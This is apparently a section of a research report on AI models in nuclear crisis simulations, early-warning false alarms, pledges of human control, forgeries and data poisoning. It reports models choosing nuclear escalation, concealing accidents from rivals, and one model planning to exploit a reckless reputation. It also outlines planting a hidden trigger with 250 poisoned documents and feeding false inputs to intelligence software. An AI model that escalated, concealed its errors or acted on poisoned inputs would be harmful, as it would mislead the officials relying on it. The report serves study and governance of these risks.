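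All five models escalated at the start, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the two weeks. In some runs the escalation score jumped by more than half in a single turn, and the researchers found no pattern that would have predicted these jumps. Every model built up its armed forces, although disarmament was an available action. Nuclear attacks made up about 0.2% of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat in the simulations without an initial incident, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched one. GPT-4-Base chose nuclear attack in 7% of its actions, and once justified an attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." This version of GPT-4 lacks the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm.

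These models are now several generations old, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that Xu and colleagues got similar results from 12 newer models in 2025.

Rivera and colleagues had no human players to compare with the models. Lamparth and colleagues, also in 2024, gave national security experts and language models the same crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. According to a summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed with the details of the scenario. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compared several models with human participants and found that both groups took more severe actions in the second round than in the first. Part of the escalation may therefore come from the scenarios,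 which usually get worse as they go on.

### Three models in 21 nuclear crises

Payne (2026) ran the most detailed of these experiments in *AI Arms and Influence*, using OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One player led a state with 1,944 nuclear warheads and 16 army divisions, and the other led one with 347 warheads and 140 divisions.

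On each turn, a model assessed the situation and forecast its rival's next move. It then announced an intention, which Payne calls a signal, and chose an action, which did not have to match the signal. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The models were given only descriptions of the options, not the value between −95 and 1,000 that the program assigned to each option.

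Payne also built in accidents. Once a state took a step at the nuclear level, such as announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the program would replace its choice with one up to three rungs higher. Only that state knew the escalation was accidental.

The game's rules rewarded escalation. The side that chose the higher rung on the escalation ladder gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' choices, and a lead of five points won the game. Threats to destroy cities earned much less until someone had used a nuclear weapon, which gave players a reason to use one. A state could win by launching an all-out nuclear attack if its rival did not do the same on that turn. In reality, a rival with second-strike capability would make such a victory worthless.

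News reports often quoted a figure of 95% from this study, which Payne gives for two different things. Both sides made nuclear signals in 95% of games, and at least one side did in every game. He also reports "tactical nuclear use", meaning strikes with smaller nuclear weapons on military targets, in 95% of games. There were 21 games, so each figure must mean 20 of them. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, give the second figure correctly but describe the first as the share of games in which at least one side signalled.

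Even the figure for tactical use may overstate how many games involved a nuclear explosion. Payne counted every action at or above the rung for a limited nuclear strike, but two of the higher rungs are only threats. A player that went straight from conventional war to threatening cities would therefore count as having used a tactical weapon. Payne mentions three occasions when a state made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. Accidents also moved some actions to a higher rung than the model had chosen.

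All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately on turn 4 of a game in which it was told that the enemy was about to strike first and that hesitation meant annihilation. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated a choice that was already extreme. Claude threatened to destroy cities in 64% of its games but never did.

No model chose any of the eight options for concession or surrender. The mildest action the models took, returning to positions held before the crisis, made up 6.9% of all actions. After a nuclear threat or strike, the other side de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

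Accidents affected 18 of the 21 games. The instructions prompted models to consider telling their rivals about an accident, but none did, and the rivals treated the unexplained moves as deliberate. After one accident, Gemini wrote that it would exploit its new reputation for recklessness. Payne compares the rivals' mistake to the human habit of explaining other people's behaviour by their character rather than their circumstances. The comparison is a little unfair, since the program hid the accidents and most nuclear moves were intentional. Still, the games show how an accidental escalation can cause a miscalculation when one side hides the accident and the other cannot find out about it.

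### What deadlines changed

Nine of Payne's games had no deadline beyond a limit of 40 turns. In the other twelve, the scenario set a deadline between turns 12 and 20, and whichever side held more territory then would win. The table leaves out the three games in which a model played itself.

| Model | Won without a deadline | Won with a deadline | Won overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) | 8 of 12 (67%) |
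| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) | 6 of 12 (50%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 4 of 12 (33%) |

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior more than any other model's. Without a deadline, it usually kept its actions restrained even while losing, and its rivals learned that they could escalate safely. With a deadline, it reached the level of tactical nuclear use in every game. On the last turn of one contest over mineral deposits, it wrote that there was "no future turn to recover" and ordered a limited nuclear strike, which won the game.

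The other models did not predict this. In one game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 of 12 and interpreted GPT-5.2's restraint as weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won. Gemini twice cited GPT-5.2's record of empty threats just before GPT-5.2 destroyed it. Both losers miscalculated in the ordinary sense, because they predicted GPT-5.2's next move from how it had behaved in circumstances that had since changed.

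These percentages come from few games. If GPT-5.2's six defeats had fallen at random among its twelve games, the chance that all four games without a deadline were defeats would have been about 3%. The same calculation for Claude's six wins without a deadline also gives about 3%. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the deadlines are not the only possible cause. The games with deadlines also had more alarming stories, including a plot to overthrow the player's government and an imminent nuclear attack. The instructions for one included the line "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

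A deadline in this experiment also limited the number of turns, not the time a model had to think. As the last turn approached, restraint could no longer bring later benefits, and a rival had fewer chances to retaliate. The experiment therefore resembles the situation of a leader who expects to permanently lose something by waiting much more than that of a leader who has ten minutes to check a warning.

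### One decision at a time

All three companies have since released newer models. Two studies from August 2026 cover some of them, but there seem to be no published crisis tests of the models released later that year.

The first is the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, and the company Scale AI. CSIS researchers had earlier tested seven models on 400 foreign policy scenarios, using over 66,000 question-and-answer pairs. Elbaum and Panter (2025) report in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* that the models in that test differed widely, and that the small Llama 3.1 8B was far more escalatory than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

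The new benchmark covers nuclear policy. Eight models gave about 380,000 answers to questions about 151 scenarios, with different real countries as the decision-maker. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Each time, the model made a single recommendation, and no rival responded.

Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and in 10% when they advised the United States, the lowest rate for any country. In the test with 400 scenarios, however, the United States and Britain had been the most aggressive roles. One possible reason for the differences between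 countries is that models were following what they had learned about each country's nuclear doctrine. In a small follow-up, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. Jensen and colleagues do not call the differences a bias, since different advice may suit different states.

The figure of less than 2% in this benchmark is a share of answers, while the 95% in Payne's games is a share of whole games. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 actions by the two players together. If each action had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, about 47% of games would include at least one (1 − 0.98³¹). Reaching 95% would take a chance of about 9% per action. So the length of the games could account for much of the gap. The rest could come from rules that reward escalation, rivals that escalate in return, or Payne's broad definition of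 tactical use.

Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, shuffling the order of the options. A model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the escalation questions overall, with rates ranging from 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked once would see only one of these answers and might assume the model would always give it. Shrivastava and colleagues had earlier found the same problem in military crisis simulations, where rewording a question or repeating it changed the decision. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation but also recommended nuclear use most often, so a consistent model is not necessarily cautious.

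The language of the reasoning can matter too. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a game in which only their side had nuclear weapons and a launch guaranteed victory. The instructions told them that their leaders expected them to win and did not mention civilians or morality. These are the launch rates for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 30 runs in each condition:

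| Position of the side with nuclear weapons | Instructions in English | Instructions in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Losing badly | 97% | 90% |
| Level with its rival | 93% | 17% |
| Winning easily | 40% | 0% |

Touchent then kept the instructions for the last case in English and added an order for Sonnet to write its analysis in a particular language. Sonnet launched in 93% of runs when told to use English and in 37% when told to use Japanese. Translation errors cannot explain the difference, because the instructions were in English both times. Adding the order to use English raised the rate from 40% to 93%. Few officials would expect such a minor instruction to affect a recommendation about nuclear war.

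### Reducing escalation with simple instructions

If small changes in wording can make a model more aggressive, other small changes should make it less aggressive. Elbaum and Panter tested this with a version of the simulation by Rivera and colleagues. They used Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, because they assumed it would be hard to restrain. They varied its temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses each word, and added fewer than 50 words to its instructions.

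| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature of 1) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature of 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature of 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Short summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Request to plan for unwanted reactions by rivals | 4.61 | 28% |
| Request to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

The request to think about de-escalation also eliminated nuclear attacks, which had averaged 0.08 per nation per simulation. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to keep language models out of national security work are premature, because users without technical training can make these changes for free.

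The results come from one model, one starting scenario and ten runs of each version. They measure only how much the model escalated, so a model that always recommended surrender would score very well. Elbaum and Panter note that their simulation cannot measure how well each nation achieved its other aims. Advice can be too weak as well as too aggressive. In Payne's games without a deadline, GPT-5.2's restraint encouraged its rivals to escalate.

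Instructions can also make a model more likely to escalate. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models on a dispute over Greenland. The models escalated in 10.7% of rounds with neutral instructions, 10.9% with instructions that stressed legal norms, and 28.6% with instructions that emphasised coercion. If a model is cautious only when asked to be, its advice will reflect the mood of whoever writes the question, and in a crisis that person may already be thinking about threats.

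### Training text or the goals of the game

Researchers disagree about why models escalate, and the remedy depends on the cause. Panda and Reddie, who study nuclear weapons with wargames, attribute escalation to the text models learn from. The classic books on nuclear strategy analyse threats, commitment and resolve. Much less has been written about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war after a few strikes. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on rivals believing them, and they voice their doubts in private meetings whose records never reach a model. Rivera and colleagues suggested a similar explanation in 2024 and said it needed testing. Panda and Reddie call their explanation plausible but unproven, and urge strategists to write more about restraint, partly so that future models can learn from it.

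In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) suspect that escalation comes from the design of the games. The two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, had AI players lead two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, in a border crisis. In the first test, the players set their own aims, and the crisis led to nuclear demonstrations but no war. In the second, Red received new tactical nuclear weapons, and both sides still found a way out of the crisis. In the third, League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

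They ran each test only a few times and do not claim that their results are conclusive. Their players also described their moves in their own words, while Payne's chose from a menu. A long menu of military options might itself suggest escalation, so the first two tests may have stayed calm partly because they had no menu. But the lack of a menu cannot explain the difference between the second and third tests if only the goal changed.

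Earlier results fit the idea that models' goals affect their behavior. Payne awarded victory based on territory, and Touchent instructed the models to win. Rivera and colleagues gave their nations conflicting aims even in simulations that began without an incident, and acknowledge that they did not sufficiently study agents without such aims. In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, where models had no rival to beat, they almost never recommended nuclear use.

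But goals cannot be the whole explanation, because models with the same goal behaved very differently. In Touchent's game, GPT-5.2 launched in every English run even when it was winning easily, while Claude Opus 4.6 never launched in that position. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the same goal throughout, but its choice changed with the language it reasoned in. Touchent suggests that Japanese texts associate nuclear weapons with their victims more strongly than English texts do. If so, training text does shape these choices, and some of it encourages restraint.

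A later stage of training also seems to matter. After a model has learned from text, companies usually have people rate its answers and adjust it towards the ones they prefer. Payne suggests that this process taught GPT-5.2 a restraint that gave way only when a deadline made defeat certain. Panda and Reddie attribute roughly the opposite hypothesis to Payne, that the process makes models escalate. Simulations by Rivera and colleagues support Payne's suggestion, since GPT-4-Base, which lacked this training, launched far more nuclear attacks than GPT-4.

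League and Dawson propose an experiment to separate the effects they could not. Researchers would take one version of one model and one scenario, and vary two things. The players would either set their own goals or receive them, and would either describe their moves freely or choose from a menu. A few hundred games would be enough. With invented results, the comparison might look like this:

| Illustrative share of games with nuclear use | Free moves | Menu of moves |
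|---|---|---|
| Players set their own goals | 10% | 20% |
| The game sets the goals | 70% | 80% |

In this example, setting the goals adds 60 percentage points and using a menu adds 10, so the goals would be the main cause. If the menu raised the share only when the game also set the goals, that increase would come from the combination of the two. If nuclear use were common in all four cases, the model or the scenario would again be the more likely cause.

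The experiment would not test the theory about training text directly. To do that, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on different collections of text, for example with and without extra material on restraint, and compare how they play. That would cost far more than running a few hundred games.

League and Dawson argue that if the structure of the games causes escalation, the earlier studies measured the games rather than the models. That would correct a scientific mistake but give governments little reassurance, because a government that asks for advice in a crisis has objectives and will normally state them, perhaps as bluntly as Red's were stated. A model that escalates only when given an objective could still be a dangerous adviser.

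### Why more runs do not reveal a bias

Running the same model many times shows how it tends to answer, but not whether that tendency is sound. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale. Suppose a model recommends a blockade in 70% of runs of a crisis, when a blockade would be wise in only 40% of such cases. After ten runs, the observed share might easily be 50% or 90%. After 1,000 runs, it will almost certainly be within three or four points of 70%. The extra runs reduce the random error but leave the 30-point bias unchanged.

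To find the bias, researchers need something outside the model to compare it with. League and Dawson suggest human players, historical crises and games whose best strategy can be calculated, but each has a weakness. Human experts disagree with one another, which is one reason Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers. A model may have memorised a historical crisis. In League and Dawson's own Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever else had happened. There is also no history of nuclear war between states to compare with. Games with a known solution are usually much simpler than a real crisis.

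Comparing several models helps if they have different biases. If they all learned the same lesson from similar text, they will agree and may all be wrong.

### When governments rely on similar models

The same problem could affect several governments at once. Suppose two rivals each consult an AI adviser that misreads a crisis 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, both governments get bad advice in 1% of crises. If they share a model that makes the same errors for both, that figure rises to 10%. The chance that at least one gets bad advice falls from 19% to 10%, but whenever one government is misled, the other is too. Two governments that both mistake a military exercise for preparations to attack may each respond in a way that confirms the other's fear, with no better-informed side to calm the crisis.

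Whether a shared error makes war more likely depends on its form. Suppose, in Fearon's bargaining model, that A has a true 60% chance of winning and war costs each side the equivalent of 10% of the disputed territory. If both governments rely on an AI model that puts A's chance at 75%, A will accept 65% of the territory or more and B will concede up to 85%. Many deals remain possible because both governments make the same error. But if the AI model adds 15 points to the chances of whichever side is using it, A will put its own chance at 75% while B puts A's chance at 45%. That 30-point gap is larger than the combined costs of war, so no deal is possible. Two governments using the same AI model could therefore disagree more than if neither had used it.

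The evidence on whether different models share tendencies is mixed. In Touchent's game, five models from five companies in the United States, France and China launched in most runs under every condition, including when they were winning easily. In Payne's games, none of the three models made a concession or admitted an accident.

On the other hand, Jensen and colleagues compared the eight models in pairs and found that 27 of the 28 pairs differed significantly in their answers on escalation. Payne's models also erred in different directions when they forecast a rival's next move. GPT-5.2 tended to expect too little aggression and Gemini too much, while Claude's errors roughly cancelled out. The models in Jensen and colleagues' study were more alike on whether a state should pursue nuclear weapons. Nearly every answer from every model was no, and none of the 28 pairs differed significantly.

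None of these comparisons measures shared errors directly. Two models can recommend nuclear threats at different rates and still get the same questions wrong, and two models can agree because both are right. A direct test would need questions with known answers, such as whether a set of reports came from an exercise or from preparations for an attack. If each model got 20% of the questions wrong and their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 4% of the questions. If both were wrong on 12%, they would share many of their mistakes, and a government that used one to check the other would catch fewer errors than it expected.

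## False warnings from sensors, forged evidence and corrupted data

A government whose advisers reason well can still miscalculate if their evidence is false. A warning system may report missiles that nobody launched, an enemy may forge a video or a phone call, and someone may tamper with the data that an AI system learns from. The best-documented errors occurred in nuclear early-warning systems, decades before modern AI.

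### How early warning works

Early warning matters most to a state that might launch on warning, firing its nuclear weapons after it detects an attack but before the attack lands. In the American system, satellites with infrared sensors detect the heat of a rocket's engines soon after launch. Some minutes later, radars on the ground can detect the missile. The two kinds of sensor rely on different physical effects, so something that triggers one by mistake, such as sunlight on a cloud, should not trigger the other. Computers process the readings and send them to command centres, where officers judge whether the threat is real before anyone alerts the president.

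Machine learning could be used at several of these steps. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that the arms company Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks. The software estimates whether an object is a missile from its speed, shape and altitude. Other programs could compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or look for odd readings that suggest a broken sensor. The Pentagon has also announced plans for software that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. Agahi thinks AI may be good at detecting launches but worse at judging whether a launch is an attack, which depends on the political and military context.

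Scharre and Depp (2026) report in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear uses of AI are taking "a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although work continues on protecting nuclear communications from hackers. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2025) describes a workshop on the subject where presenters worried more about AI output that has to support a fast decision and that nobody can check than about output that people can check without time pressure. Attendees knew of no process for assessing proposals to use more AI in nuclear command.

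### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of the American bomber and missile forces showed a massive Soviet attack. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command plane, though the president was not aboard. Officers contacted the radar sites and checked the satellite data directly. They found no sign of an attack, and the alert ended within minutes. Congress's auditors later reported that test data simulating an attack had got into the live warning computers.

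In the early hours of 3 June 1980, screens at the bomber and missile headquarters showed missiles coming from submarines, then more of them. Bomber crews started their engines. But NORAD's own screens showed no attack, the missile counts changed in ways that made no sense, and the sensors had again detected nothing. The same thing happened three days later, while engineers were still looking for the fault. They traced it to a 46-cent computer chip. The system constantly sent messages reporting zero missiles, to show that the lines were working, and the chip had replaced some of the zeros with twos.

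Robert Gates, later director of the CIA, writes in his memoir *From the Shadows* (1996) that one such alarm reached Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning. A colleague phoned to report 220 missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was about to call Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected nothing. This was probably the June 1980 alarm, since the 1979 alarm came in the daytime.

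On 26 September 1983, Oko, a new Soviet satellite system, falsely reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and that he did not fully trust the new system. Ground radars detected no missiles. Investigators concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket engines.

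Accounts differ on how close this came to war. Horowitz writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that neither country would ever have decided to fire based on one system's data. Russia has an interest in saying so, but other people stood between Petrov and a launch, and they would have had radar data to consult. However, Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, and relations with the United States were so bad that the officers above Petrov might easily have believed an attack was under way.

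### How much an alarm should change a leader's mind

Petrov asked how likely an attack of that kind was, and that likelihood can matter more than the quality of the detector. Suppose a detector catches 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once every 27 years. In peacetime, the chance of an attack on any given day might be one in a million. Over a billion such days, the detector would catch 990 of 1,000 attacks and give about 100,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alarms would signal a real attack.

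Now suppose a crisis raises the chance of an attack that day to 1 in 1,000. A million such days would bring 1,000 attacks. The detector would catch 990 of them and give only about 100 false alarms, so its alarms would now be right about 91% of the time.

The chance that an alarm is real is dp / [dp + f(1 − p)], where p is the chance of an attack as judged before the alarm, d is the share of attacks that the detector catches, and f is the chance that it raises an alarm when there is no attack.

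| Chance of attack before the alarm | Days with a false alarm | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 99% |

A leader is right to take an alarm more seriously during a crisis, but the 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack is a guess. If the true chance is 1 in 10,000, the alarm has a 50% chance of being real, while the leader believes it has a 91% chance. A crisis may also make false alarms more common, because forces move around, crews hold exercises and rivals jam one another's sensors. If false alarms became ten times as frequent, the chance that an alarm was real would fall from 91% to 50%.

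A second sensor can help a great deal if it is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent. If it raises no alarm during the crisis, the chance of an attack falls from 91% to about 9%, because it would miss a real attack only 1% of the time. Officers in 1979 and 1980 reasoned in much the same way when they checked the sensors themselves. If both sensors raise the alarm, an attack is about 99% likely even in peacetime. But if a single fault can set off both, the second alarm adds little evidence of an attack.

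Real systems also produce many more doubtful signals than the detector in this example. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater reported in 1980 that American officers had evaluated 147 possible threats in 18 months, nearly two a week, and had quickly dismissed almost all of them.

### What machine learning would change

Better pattern recognition might have exposed two of the three famous errors sooner. Software trained on years of satellite images could have learned to recognise sunlight on high clouds. A program that compared the missile counts of June 1980 with the sensor readings could have detected the mismatch in seconds. Agahi points out that technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms, so software that recognises a faulty sensor would be especially useful.

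The 1979 alarm would have been harder to identify as false this way. Engineers had designed the test data to look like a Soviet attack, so a program that was better at recognising attacks would have been more likely to mistake the data for a real one. A label on each message showing whether it came from a sensor or a test would have been more useful.

Engineers can use data from real missile tests and space launches to train software to recognise a single launch. But to train it to recognise a large attack, they would need simulated data, which include only the attacks and harmless events that the simulation's designers thought of. If Oko's designers had used machine learning but left cloud reflections like those that caused the 1983 false alarm out of the training data, the system could have made the same mistake with high confidence.

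It is also hard to measure how often such a system would fail. To be 95% sure that false alarms occur on no more than one day in 10,000, engineers would have to run the system for about 30,000 days, or 82 years, without a false alarm. They could also test it on old sensor recordings, but those contain only conditions that have already occurred.

Horowitz warns that adversaries or third parties might hack an early-warning algorithm or feed it false signals. A state has little reason to make its rival think it has launched missiles, since the rival might retaliate. But it might want to hide a real attack, and a third party might want two other states to fight. Even the possibility of spoofing could be dangerous if it led officers to dismiss a real warning.

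Horowitz also worries that armed forces that trusted such software completely would employ fewer watch officers or remove them altogether. If each officer independently had a 70% chance of recognising a false alarm, three officers would all miss it 2.7% of the time, while one officer alone would miss it 30% of the time. The real benefit of having three would be smaller, because officers with the same training and the same screen tend to make the same mistakes. Automation bias could weaken the check even if no officers were removed.

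Combining sensor data could remove another safeguard. If software merges the readings into one number, such as a 94% chance of attack, an officer may not notice that the radars have detected nothing. A safer display would show each sensor's reading separately and let officers contact the radar sites directly, as they did in 1979.

### Why governments might keep machines away from the launch decision

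AI Frontiers argues that no government is likely to let AI decide to fire nuclear weapons, now or later, although many worries about nuclear AI involve that scenario. Engineers have found it very hard to build AI that an enemy cannot manipulate through its inputs. Leaders would also be giving up the most important decision of their lives, and a democratic leader who proposed it would face public outrage. Authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a nuclear launch.

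The same article argues that armed forces have little use for AI in nuclear war. AI helps find and strike thousands of moving targets, as American and Israeli forces did in Iran in 2026, whereas nuclear weapons mostly have large targets that planners chose in advance. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests that China's armed forces published found none for nuclear decisions. This is decent evidence about China's ordinary military priorities, but published requests would probably not reveal a secret nuclear project.

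The Soviet Union came close to automating retaliation. It built a system called Perimeter to strike back even if an American attack killed its leaders. Accounts differ on how Perimeter worked and whether it was ever fully deployed. In most of them, according to Horowitz, the system would notify the General Staff if it detected signs of a nuclear attack. If nobody answered, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the order to launch.

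According to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), Soviet planners rejected a fully automatic system and built one that left the final decision to a few officers in a deep bunker. The officers would decide once the leadership had activated the system, contact with the leadership had been lost and sensors had detected nuclear explosions.

If Hoffman is right, even a government that feared a surprise attack on its leaders refused to let a machine fire by itself, which supports the argument in AI Frontiers. But the officers in the bunker would have had almost no way to find out what had happened, and they had been trained to launch in that situation. The argument that leaders never surrender such a decision is also much weaker here, because Perimeter was meant for use when the leaders were dead.

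Perimeter may have made false alarms less dangerous. A leader who is sure that retaliation will follow his own death has less reason to fire at the first warning and can wait for proof. But the system itself could malfunction. Horowitz expects states confident in their second-strike capability to avoid such risks, and less confident states to be more tempted to take them. The claim that no government would automate a launch is therefore weakest for governments that expect to lose their leaders or their missiles in the first minutes of a war.

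### Pledges to keep humans in control

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (Saltini and Pan, 2024, *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*). In AI Frontiers' view, they agreed so easily because neither had ever considered doing otherwise. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists similar statements by seven nuclear-armed states, though the statements differ in what they cover.

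| Who made the statement | What humans are to control |
|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, August 2022 | All actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions about nuclear weapons |
| United States and China, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| US Congress, in the defence act for 2025 | The execution of the president's decisions, through "positive human actions" |
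| India, February 2026 | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons |
| United States, May 2026 | Informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
| Russia, 2026 | Not specified, but human judgement is to "play a decisive role" |
| Pakistan, in a submission to the UN | Decisions to use nuclear weapons |

The list contains no statement from Israel or North Korea.

People kept control of the decision whether to use nuclear weapons throughout the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983, so a pledge about that decision alone would have changed nothing. The American, British and French wording addresses the problem more directly because it also covers how leaders are informed. But it doesn't specify, for example, whether software may delete a suspected false track before an officer sees it. The Arms Control Association notes that there are no agreed definitions and that the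 major nuclear-armed states are not discussing how to apply the principle. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI-nuclear nexus* (2025) also finds that national positions and the meaning of terms such as "human control" are unclear.

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command systems, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The Assembly demanded human control and oversight of these systems and urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies declaring that AI in them will not start a decision on nuclear use by itself. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it, although the text mentioned the American, British and French pledges. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) points out that no nuclear-armed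 state voted for the resolution.

The United States repeated its own pledge five months later, so it seems to object more to international rules than to human control. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that American diplomats opposed a companion resolution on military AI because they feared "a global governance regime" for the technology. That resolution passed anyway and led to talks in Geneva in June 2026, which *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes as the first such meeting held under the UN.

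Countries without nuclear weapons have continued to press for limits on AI. In November, Luna reported in *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva* (2026) that Mexico was promoting an initiative to stop AI from making decisions about the use of weapons of mass destruction. On 4 December, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. All nine of those states boycotted the conference, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure* (2026).

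More specific measures would be easier to verify than a general pledge. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) proposes technical talks on "firebreaks", automatic barriers in command systems that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. It also recommends moving away from plans for prompt retaliation. This would give officers a better chance to discover that a warning was false.

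### Forged calls, videos and orders

A forger can deceive a leader without tampering with any sensor. In November 2008, during the terrorist attacks in Mumbai, a man claiming to be India's foreign minister phoned Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, and threatened war. The caller used no AI, but he was convincing enough that Pakistan put its air force on high alert. Condoleezza Rice, then US secretary of state, writes in her memoir *No Higher Honor* (2011) that she reached the real minister, who said he had made no such threat.

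AI makes such impersonation easier and more convincing. In 2025 someone used an AI imitation of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, to contact three foreign ministers. American officials noticed, and nothing suggests that any of the ministers acted on the messages. A simple precaution is to end an unexpected call and ring back on a known number or an official hotline. Rice's call to Delhi in 2008 served the same purpose, but a leader who believes missiles are on their way may not take the time to check.

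A forged video of a president ordering a nuclear strike would be unlikely to cause a launch, because missile crews act on coded orders that they can authenticate. A forged order to surrender or mobilise, aimed at ordinary soldiers or the public, faces fewer checks. In March 2022 hackers posted a fake video on a news channel's website that showed Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their arms. It had little effect. Ukraine's government had warned people to expect such a video, the fake was crude, and Zelensky quickly appeared in a real video to deny it.

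A fake can also pressure a leader who knows it is false. In the first example of Fearon's bargaining model, A and B could settle by giving A between 50% and 70% of the territory. Suppose a fabricated video then appears to show B's soldiers killing civilians from A, and A's public demands revenge. If A's leader expects to lose support by settling, and considers that loss as bad as losing 25% of the territory, they will now want at least 75%. B will still concede at most 70%, so no deal is possible, even though neither government believes the video.

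### Poisoned data

Data poisoning means putting false or harmful material into the data that an AI system learns from or consults. Unlike a forged video, poisoned data can mislead officials who never see it, because they see only the AI system's confident conclusion. Klare reports that many experts, including former military officers, fear that corrupted data could lead to hasty or misguided nuclear launch decisions. In *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*, Karim (2026) reports that Braulio Fausto, a Mexican diplomat, warned that AI systems could build misinformation directly into military responses.

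A small amount of text may be enough to poison a language model. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 harmful documents could plant a hidden trigger in models of several sizes, even though the larger models were trained on far more clean text. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, which anyone would notice. It would probably be harder to make a model misjudge one country's intentions in a crisis while behaving normally otherwise.

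An attacker might be able to mislead intelligence software without altering its training. The software reads new reports, web pages and intercepted messages, and a rival can plant false ones where it expects the software to look. AI Frontiers reports that recent Chinese war games practised ways to "break intelligence", in preparation for battles in which each side's AI distorts what the other side's AI perceives. Human analysts can fall for planted reports too, but they may read the same report differently, whereas copies of one program will tend to make the same mistake.

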